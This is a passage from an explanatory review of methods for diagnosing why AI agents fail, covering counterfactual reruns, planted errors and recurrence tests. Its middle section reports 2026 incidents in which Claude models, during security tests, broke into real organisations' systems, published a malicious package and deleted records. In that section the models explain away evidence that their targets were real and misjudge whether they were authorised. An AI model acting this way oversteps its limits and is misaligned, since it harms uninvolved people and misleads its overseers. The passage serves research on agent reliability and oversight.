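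Investigators could apply the same idea to the four kinds of failure. They would mix failed and successful runs, cut each one off just before an important action, and ask readers to label any errors without telling them how the run ended. If readers found interpretation errors as often in the successful runs as in the failed ones, those errors would be a poor explanation of the failures.

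## Testing a cause by changing the run

When readers name the decisive step in a failed run, they are guessing how the run would have ended without the mistake. In a counterfactual test, an experimenter checks that guess by correcting the mistake, keeping everything before it the same, and letting the agent continue. If the agent succeeds much more often, the mistake probably helped cause the failure.

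### How the test works

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one, and rerunning the system from there, turns the failure into a success. The agent still chooses the later actions itself and can fail again, so correcting a mistake that it had already repaired in the original run usually won't change the outcome.

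Experimenters can also correct a whole stage of the agent's work instead of one action. In an oracle intervention, they give the agent a perfect result for one stage, such as the exact state of the task at every step, and measure how much its success rate changes.

One successful rerun is weak evidence, because language-model agents rarely act exactly the same way twice. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in five, five reruns without any correction have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. The experimenter therefore needs many reruns with the correction and many without it.

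Restarting a run from the middle can also change it by accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and let a fixed script continue from it. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different moments after a restart. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

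The differences never affected the final result in this test, because the script retried each tool until it worked. A language model might give up or try something else. Exact replay may also be impossible when another company hosts the model. When the researchers sent identical requests to one such model again, none of the four replies they could compare matched the original.

Correcting what an agent believes doesn't undo what it has already done. If it deleted a file at step 40, telling it at step 41 that the file was important won't bring it back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the project was reset to a correct version each time, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. An experimenter who corrects only the agent's history will miss this kind of damage.

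Few researchers test a cause by changing the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp twice had a language model classify 41 papers on agent failures. One pass found a single paper that restored a working state from the middle of a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

### When two errors need correcting

Even a perfect experiment may not identify a single cause. Suppose the agent that is clearing the temporary folder makes two of the earlier mistakes at once. It takes the live `orders` disk for an old copy, and it expects its deletion command to stop where that disk begins. The success rates below are invented:

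| What the experimenter corrects | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The state: the disk holds live orders | 25% |
| The forecast: the command will erase the disk | 25% |
| Both | 80% |

Without help, the agent succeeds in 20% of runs because it sometimes deletes the scratch files by name without touching the disk. Telling it either that the orders are live or that the command will erase the disk makes little difference. In the first case it still expects the command to spare the orders, and in the second it still thinks the disk is worthless. It needs both facts to have a good reason to detach the disk first.

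Correcting both errors raises success from 20% to 80%, but the state's share of that 60-point gain depends on the order. If the experimenter corrects the state first, success rises to 25%, so the state gets 5 points and the forecast gets 55. If the experimenter corrects the forecast first, success also rises to 25%, and correcting the state then adds 55 points. Averaged over the two orders, each correction gets 30 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain fairly.

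The same average can come from cases that call for different fixes. Suppose instead that either fact alone would make the agent stop and ask the user, so that correcting either error raises success to 80% and correcting the other as well adds nothing. Each error then accounts for 60 points if corrected first and none if corrected second, which again averages 30. Here the engineer can fix whichever error is easier to fix, while in the original case fixing only one would be almost useless. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the four success rates.

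In the original case, calling either error the sole cause would be misleading. Both are needed to explain most of the failures, yet neither would appear to matter much in a test that corrected one error at a time. In and colleagues attribute disagreements about causes to complex dependencies between agents and to ambiguous records. In this example, people could reasonably disagree about the cause even with a complete record and exact success rates.

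Testing every combination of stages also quickly comes to require many runs, because each additional stage doubles the number of conditions. Four stages require 16 conditions, each with enough runs to estimate a success rate.

### Perfect help in three small worlds

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, tested several combinations of corrections in worlds simple enough for a program to calculate the best action at any moment. They could give the agent three kinds of help before each action:

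- an exact description of the current state
- a hint that describes the next small part of an optimal plan
- a pruned history, which removes all earlier steps and leaves only the task and the current state

Most of the experiments used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but their built-in thinking mode was off. Each kind of help usually increased success, but the most useful kind differed from one world to another.

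In ListWorld, the agent has to shorten a list by removing items from left to right. It removes an item by giving its position, and the position of every later item then drops by one. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 9, 2 and the agent has to remove the 4 and the 9. Counting from zero, the 9 starts at position 2. After the agent removes the 4, the 9 is at position 1, so an agent that still uses position 2 will remove the 2 by mistake and can't put it back. Pruning the history helped most here, which suggests that old versions of the list were confusing the agent.

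In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure for a particular value, opening one branch point at a time. Giving the agent the exact state helped most, probably because it otherwise has to remember which branches it has not yet explored. In GridWorld, the agent walks across a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. Giving it the plan helped, the exact state made little difference, and pruning the history lowered success. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that knowing where it came from helps the agent.

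The effects also depended on model size. The researchers gave larger models harder tasks so that all sizes started from similar success rates. Pruning the history helped the two smaller models but harmed the two larger ones, while larger models tended to gain more from the exact state. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o also began to do worse with a pruned history in ListWorld. An engineer who found that pruning helped a small model could therefore make a larger one worse by applying it there.

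The experiments don't fully separate planning from the earlier stages. The program works out its hint from the true state, so a hint to go right will help an agent that has lost its place as well as one that plans badly. The gain from a perfect plan can therefore come partly from preventing failures that began with a wrong belief. In general, a perfect result for a late stage can make up for errors in earlier ones.

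Help can also fail because the model doesn't use it. Rakhsha and colleagues found that models did worse when the worked examples in their prompts didn't include the same kind of help as the real task. They acknowledge that their method relies on the model following what it is given. The file-lock agents, for example, often tried to move files that a correct table in their prompt listed as locked. So if giving an agent the exact state helps only a little, that doesn't prove the agent already knew it.

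Even without help, the agents chose an optimal action at most steps. In some settings they did so more than 60% of the time but almost never completed the task. A judge who checked random steps would mostly find good ones, especially in ListWorld, where one wrong removal ruins the run.

### When users change their minds

An agent may also need to track what its user currently wants. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned automatically scored tasks, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requests. For instance, a user might ask for a program in one language and later switch to another. The scoring depends only on the final version of the task.

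For all eight models in the main comparison, the share of tasks with full marks was 34 to 45 percentage points lower after the most difficult conversations than when the model received the final task in a single message. Claude Opus 4.7's share, for example, fell from 59.2% to 18.4%.

The researchers gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, different kinds of help on 125 medium-difficulty tasks to find out how much of the loss came from not knowing the user's current requests. StateForge, their own tool, uses a language model to keep an updated list of these requests.

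| What the model received | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list of current requests | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the exact final requests | 0.549 |
| Only the final task, in one message | 0.778 |

Giving the model the exact final requests raised its score by 0.182, about 44% of the 0.411 gap between the conversation and the single message. Failing to work out those requests was therefore a substantial part of the problem, but the model still scored much lower than it did with the single message.

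The length of the conversation explains little of the rest. In a separate comparison, a conversation with just as many turns but no changes of mind scored 0.734. The rest probably came from outdated requests, or from the model's earlier replies to them, which were still in the prompt next to the correct list. In tasks that required a tool call, a common mistake was to put the user's new value in the wrong field.

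The 44% also depends on the order of the corrections. It is the gain from supplying the exact requests while the old conversation is still there. The experimenters can't reverse the order, because removing the conversation before supplying the requests would leave the model without a task. *LUMINA* has the same limitation. Its agents needed either their history or the state, so only six of the eight combinations were possible.

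The figure is also rough. From 125 tasks, the researchers estimate that StateForge's gain of 0.100 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.030 to 0.171, and the gain from the exact requests must be similarly uncertain. It is also unclear whether StateForge helps because it tracks the requests. Zhang and colleagues could not show that StateForge did better than simpler summaries that used the same number of model calls and the same amount of text.

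### Four checks on a navigating agent

*LUMINA* and the study of changing requests supply help across whole sets of tasks, so they measure average effects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, correct errors in individual runs instead. Their method, CanTest, examines agents that follow written directions through simulated homes, such as "walk from the kitchen to the living room". It checks four parts of the agent's work separately:

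| Part | What the check compares | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The objects the agent reports, and where it places them in the image, with the output of an image-recognition model | 84–86% |
| Memory | The agent's description of what it has seen with a record of the earlier views | 81–84% |
| Planning | The agent's planned route with the route of a program that has the full map | 86–90% |
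| Decision | The agent's action with its own previous plan | 95–97% |

When a run fails, CanTest takes each error the checks found, replaces the faulty output with the expected one, and lets the agent continue. If the run succeeds, the error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest.

The last column shows the share of failures across three navigation systems that the researchers could repair by correcting the part CanTest had identified as the cause. The high rates are good evidence that the corrections matter. But CanTest identifies a part as the cause only if correcting it has already made the run succeed, so it is unclear why 3% to 19% of the failures remained. One possible explanation is that reruns did not always turn out the same way.

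The four parts only partly match the four kinds of failure. A decision error, in which the agent departs from its own plan, is close to a decision failure, though an agent that abandons a bad plan would fail the same check. No part checks forecasts separately, so if an agent correctly sees a narrow gap but wrongly expects to fit through it, the error will appear under planning. The planning program also has the whole map, much as *STOCKTAKE*'s reference policy had probabilities that the agents lacked, so replacing the agent's route with the program's can make up for something the agent never saw.

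CanTest found similar numbers of failures for each part, partly because its scoring gives less weight to a part once it has found many failures there. It also searches for new test cases, so its counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of failure is. Because it corrects one error at a time, it would usually find no cause in the invented case with two mistakes.

### Planting an error in a successful run

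Researchers can also reverse the test by adding an error to a run that succeeded. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to create a large test for judge models. A program replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. The program records where it put the error, so nobody has to read the run and guess which step was at fault. The test contains 12,326 failed runs based on tasks from 26 benchmarks.

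The exact replay improves on some earlier methods. *AgenTracer*, for example, also replays runs and plants errors to produce labelled failures, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it regenerates the whole run. Liu and colleagues object that the part before the planted error can then change too. If it does, the failure may have come from that change instead of the planted error.

Even with exact replay, the planted error may not have caused the failure. Suppose the agents would succeed 80% of the time from the point where the replay ends, and the program plants a harmless error. One run in five will fail anyway, and the error will look like the cause. Repeating the rest of the run without the error would show how often the agents fail anyway.

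A larger concern is whether planted errors resemble the ones agents make themselves. There are several reasons to expect differences:

- Agents tend to make mistakes where they find a task difficult. A planted error comes in a run that the agents could complete.
- An agent's own mistake usually fits what it believed at the time. An agent that misreads a grade will go on to calculate the wrong allowance quite logically. A planted error may clash with the reasoning around it.
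- Natural failures usually contain several mistakes, most of which the agent repairs, so a judge has to work out which one mattered.

In Xu and Gao's audit, superficial clues exposed far more planted errors than natural ones. This suggests that a judge's score on planted errors is a poor guide to how well it will do on real failures.

*LongRCA Bench* instead uses 1,140 failures that occurred without planted errors, many of them in long programming tasks. In one run, the labelled mistake is at step 52, where an agent changes a function that deletes invitations but fails to clean up a related record. Natural failures are closer to what engineers face, but their labels have to come from someone's judgement or from a rerun.

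Planted errors are useful for testing whether a judge can follow the consequences of a known mistake. They can't show how common each kind of failure is, because the researchers chose which errors to plant.

### Does the same error come back?

Correcting an error in one run can show that it mattered there, but an engineer also needs to know whether the agent will make the same mistake on other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to test this. After a failure, a language model writes an explanation of the error, the conditions that triggered it and what the agent should have done. The system then creates new tasks with the same conditions but different data, subjects or file formats.

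Suppose an agent works out a total from a data file but stops without saving the report that the user asked for. It might tend to stop once it has the answer, even when it still has to produce a file. A new task could ask for the results of a database query in a different format. If the agent again finds the answer and doesn't save it, the error has recurred.

The agent normally tries each new task three times, and a judge model decides whether the same error occurred in at least one of the attempts. The system calls an error "agent behavior" if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this stage:

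| Result on the new tasks | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in none of them | 48 |
| It recurred in fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| The agent tried fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, 51% never recurred and 21% met the criterion. Many explanations that seem to describe general weaknesses may therefore apply only to the task that prompted them.

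If an error doesn't recur in the new tasks, that is evidence that the agent doesn't regularly make it under the stated conditions, but the explanation of the original failure may still be right. The agent may have failed because it didn't save the report, but only because of something specific to that task, such as a confusing instruction about where to put the file. The language model may also have identified the right error but the wrong trigger, so the new tasks didn't recreate the conditions that cause the error.

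Rare errors are also easy to miss. If an agent makes an error in 10% of attempts, there is a 39% chance that the error won't appear in three tasks with three attempts each. If the agent makes it in 20% of attempts, the chance of missing it falls to 13%. But there is then a 48% chance that the error will meet the criterion for agent behaviour, so a mistake that the agent usually avoids can count as its typical behaviour.

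Recurrence doesn't prove that the error causes failures either. Agents can make the same error repeatedly in successful runs, as Kimi-K2 did when it repeated steps. To test the cause, the experimenters would also have to correct the error and see whether the agent then succeeded. Human readers accepted 90% of the descriptions the system assigned to a sample of failures, but this shows only that the descriptions fit the recorded runs.

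The new tasks can also be faulty. Huang and colleagues report 1,451 attempts to build or revise a task. In 349, the task failed a basic check, which requires a reference solution to pass and doing nothing to fail. A separate model then rejected 638 of the rest, so the system threw out 68% of the attempts. The most common problem, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323, the automatic scoring did not test what the instructions asked for, and in 255 it required something that was not in the instructions.

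The researchers examined 20 accepted tasks by hand and found that six had faults that all the checks had missed. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had an ambiguous output format. Because the sample is so small, the true share of tasks with one of these faults could be from about 15% to 52%. In some of the faulty tasks, the scoring required exact spacing or a particular order of items that the instructions had not specified. An agent can do such a task correctly and still fail, and the language model that explains the failure may then attribute it to an error the agent never made. The judge of recurrence is less exposed to this problem because it looks for the error itself and not just a failing score. But the judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that built the tasks, reviewed them and wrote the explanations, so it may make the same mistakes again.

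## Mistaken about the situation or careless about it: the Claude test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Anthropic then ran experiments to find out why the models said they were in a simulation and whether that belief affected what they did. On 9 September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned.

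### The four incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released models, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What was wrong with the test | What the model did | How it described the target |
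|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials inside the test gave access to the real internet | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software repository, and got into a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Broke into the real company's application, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
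| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Broke into an unrelated party's machine | Part of the exercise |

The July report covered only the first three. Anthropic found the fourth in August and has studied it less closely, so most of the evidence concerns the others.

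### The case for an honest mistake

The first diagnosis rests on the false statement in the prompt. The models' task was to attack, and security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models also had not broken out of the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction explaining that the environment was already connected to the internet.

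The fourth incident is further evidence for this. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up. When that failed, it tried to give up seven more times during the run. If it had been able to quit, it might not have attacked anyone.

A false statement in a prompt is an observation error caused by the harness. But if the agent trusts the statement despite good reason to doubt it, that is the agent's own mistake, as with the outdated cart list. There was already a hint of this in the July report. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The date is poor evidence of a simulation, since any model in use will see dates later than its training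 data.

Outside critics objected that Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out what drove an action. They also pointed out that no one can tell which model behaves best from three models in three different tests. They proposed inserting contrary evidence into the runs to see whether the attacks stopped. Others defended the first diagnosis because the models had not set out to attack real people and one had stopped when it recognised a real target.

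Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed the faulty set-up as well as "motivated reasoning" and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded the signs. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

### Would clearer evidence have changed the action?

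An agent can arrive at a false belief in several ways. It makes an honest mistake if it weighs the available evidence fairly and still gets the wrong answer. It fails to check if it assumes an answer that it could have tested. It holds a motivated belief if it adopts the belief because that permits the task to go on. Each of these predicts a different response when an experimenter supplies clearer evidence:

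| Kind of false belief | Effect of clearer evidence | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent changes its belief and its action | A fresh copy of the model, given the same information, makes the same mistake |
| Failure to check | The agent changes both, but would not have looked for the evidence itself | Asking the question is enough to make it reconsider |
| Motivated belief | The agent explains the evidence away, or accepts it and finds another reason to continue | With the evidence unchanged, removing the pressure to finish changes the belief |

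The belief that the target was simulated may also have made no difference to the agent's actions. An agent that would attack either way commits a decision failure, even if its belief is sincere. Anthropic calls this willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task "recklessness". It treats recklessness as separate from "biased reasoning", the term it used in September for interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing.

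To test these possibilities, the researchers restarted recorded runs with some of the evidence changed. They also interrupted runs to ask the model questions, though its answers varied with the wording.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real internet

The researchers first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs in only three outputs, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

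The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The fresh copies answered a direct question and had not read that there was no internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to doubt any single sign, but many signs together should have outweighed it. If an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, then by Bayes' rule ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even. The signs were not independent, because a complete copy of the internet would produce all of them, and Mythos 5 did describe its surroundings as "very elaborate". However, it never systematically tested whether it was in such a copy.

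The prompt also can't explain how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Yet the false statement was in the prompt from the start, and the evidence against it grew during the run. After the harness compacted the history for the second time, near the end of the run, the figure rose back to about 40%.

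The researchers used the restarts to test whether any of this affected the model's actions. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added evidence that the target was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

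A stronger version of the experiment showed that the model did respond to certainty. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of restarts it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. When it was less certain, it tolerated a substantial chance of harming someone, much like the agent that deletes a folder it thinks may hold live data. Tolerating that risk is a decision failure under almost any account of what the model believed.

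The best evidence of a motivated belief comes from follow-up questions. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. Across all the cases where it had admitted that harm was possible, it responded to this challenge by declaring the environment certainly simulated in 56% and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. The question gave it a reason to stop but no new evidence about the environment, so an honest weighing of the evidence would not have changed the estimate.

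The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its reply as a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). In another test, researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce unfounded statements.

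### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 looked worst in July because it was the only model Anthropic reported as attacking a system after recognising that it was real. But a model can know that a company is real and still wrongly believe that the company has agreed to take part. When asked at various points in the run, Opus 4.7 said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had authorisation to access the system in 75%. It had inferred this authorisation from the shared name and from being able to reach the site from the test network.

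The restarts support this reading. Here the researchers varied the evidence about permission separately from the evidence that the company was real:

| Added to the run | Restarts in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
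| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence about permission had a large effect. More proof that the company was real didn't help, because the model already accepted that. But the last two additions are also prohibitions, so the model may have obeyed them without changing its assessment of what it had been allowed to do before.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is better described as a failure to check than as either alternative. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's live system, it conceded every time that nobody had. It needed only that one question to work this out, so it had the information all along. Anthropic still calls the attack reckless, which is reasonable because the possible harm to a real company was a strong reason to ask that question first.

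### The model that stopped

After its target disappeared, the internal research model made a more serious effort to find out whether the internet it had reached was real, spending about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on tests. The security certificates were authentic, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet.

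Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, while the original had judged only 31% that way, which suggests that its mistake may not have been an honest one. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When given unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the systems it had found, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

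Anthropic also ran restarts in which the instructions included a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In restarts where it had already begun deliberating about the internet, it used the command within ten turns 40% of the time. Of all the experiments, this one came closest to removing the pressure to finish without changing the evidence. The result shows that the pressure affected the model's actions, but the reported figures do not show whether it also affected what the model concluded about the internet.

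In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that this model, the newest of the three, eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped without prompting. When the model was restarted from the same point and followed for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. Mythos 5.1, a later model, stopped in about 14%, and most of the other models tested never did.

The model's decision to stop did depend on the evidence. It never stopped when a fictitious name replaced the real company's, and it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. But the low rate of stopping means that the good outcome was partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, a run that did not stop early might have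 continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

### Bias without a motive

The experiments make it hard to argue that all the models just made a reasonable mistake. They don't show why the reasoning was biased, and at least two explanations don't require the models to have had a motive.

One possible explanation is habit. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was not real, which was true in those cases. Habit alone does not explain the run well, however, because the fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same training and usually recognised the signs of a real system.

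The other explanation is momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because its prompt is full of its own earlier steps. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of restarts if the reminder came last in the prompt and in 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder. Qwen3-8B similarly tried to move locked files because its own outdated notes listed them as unlocked. Momentum could also explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk after the harness had compacted its history, but not why it lowered its estimate of the risk as soon as someone asked about it.

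Training probably contributed. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment shows that training can reduce the bias, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

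Some of the July critics doubt that anyone can yet determine what a language model believes. If they are right, both diagnoses are weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The objection applies less to the restarts than to the follow-up questions, because the restarts measure what the model does when the evidence changes.

### What outsiders have found

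The most detailed outside evidence concerns a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs there. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

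In the worst of these incidents, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person, whom it described as a simulated "persona". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run in a simulation from an edited summary of the model's work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

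The model's arguments were often bad as well. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

Other models also attacked after similar edits, although they said when asked separately that this would harm real people. This mismatch between action and answer does not always indicate a motivated belief. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model may never have considered harm until asked, which would be a failure to check.

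These results also cast some doubt on the more hopeful part of Anthropic's second diagnosis, that current training methods can probably correct the problem. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the still newer Opus 5.5 attacked less partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment. Such an improvement might not carry over to real use.

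Another difficulty with all these replications is that a model that says it is in a simulation is right, so its belief can't count as a mistake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. The incidents support that advice, since Mythos 5 wrongly said that nothing was real.

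AISI worked closely with Anthropic on its investigation but published its own analysis. By September, Anthropic had also signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to independently review the four incidents in Anthropic's tests. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had not published a report on the incidents by early December 2026.

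METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For now, outsiders can examine one of the seven runs themselves, because Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

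## What each diagnosis implies for safety measures

Anthropic's two diagnoses of its test incidents pointed to different remedies. If a faulty set-up misled the models, the set-up needs fixing, but if the models were reckless, they need different training. Each of the four kinds of failure similarly has measures that suit it:

| Kind of failure | Suitable measures | In the deleted-folder example |
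|---|---|---|
| Observation error | Clearer tool output; a required read before a write | The harness reports that it has cut the listing short |
| Interpretation error | An explicit, updated record of the state | A list of disks marks `orders` as live |
| Forecast error | Rehearsal on a copy; actions that can be undone | The agent first runs the command on a copy of the server |
| Decision failure | Training; limits on authority | The agent's account can't delete files on other disks |

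### Clearer output and a second look

The easiest way to fix an observation error is often to change what a tool prints. In the tests for *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), a tool returned "Code executed successfully with no output" whenever an agent's code printed nothing. The message was true but ambiguous, and it made the agents perform worse. Messages help more if they include what the agent can do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised one model's repairs from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks.

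Some tools report an error even though the action succeeded, for example when a payment goes through but the confirmation times out. An agent that believes the error may pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists and lets the agent retry only if it doesn't.

A more general remedy is to have the agent check its surroundings before it acts. Instructions to do so produced most of *ACCORD*'s gain on its harder tasks, but an extra check can also do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in ALFWorld with the model Qwen3-14B. In some runs, they replaced one observation with the one from two actions earlier. They then continued each run twice from the same point, once with an extra check and once without. Over 106 tasks with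 an outdated observation, the extra check turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation was correct, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures.

In a further test on 67 tasks, the agent took the extra look four actions after the outdated observation, and this rescued ten runs. When the researchers repeated the test but hid what the agent would have seen, eight of the same ten runs still succeeded, so most of these rescues did not depend on the new information. It is unclear what did help, since asking the agent to replan without looking had almost no effect. An engineer who saw only the ten rescues would probably have credited the fresh information, so the success of a fix is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind it is correct.

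Xiao and colleagues also trained a small program to decide when another look was worth the risk. Over 300 runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. A simpler program that looked again whenever something seemed wrong did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

The state can also change between an agent's read and its write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen operations, such as publishing a data snapshot or revoking someone's access. They had another program change the data just before the write took effect. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the write unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

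| Check before the write | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | Not applicable |
| Read first, then write separately | 45.5% | Not reported |
| Write only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Reading first gave no protection in this test because the change always came after the read. The 45.5% depends on the test's design, so it doesn't measure how often such collisions happen in practice. Checking the conditions as part of the write worked best, but someone has to list those conditions correctly, and all five extra hazards that the list did not cover got through.

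The version check let no unsafe writes through when the software recorded the version itself. When the check relied on the version number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had been shown.

### A record of the state

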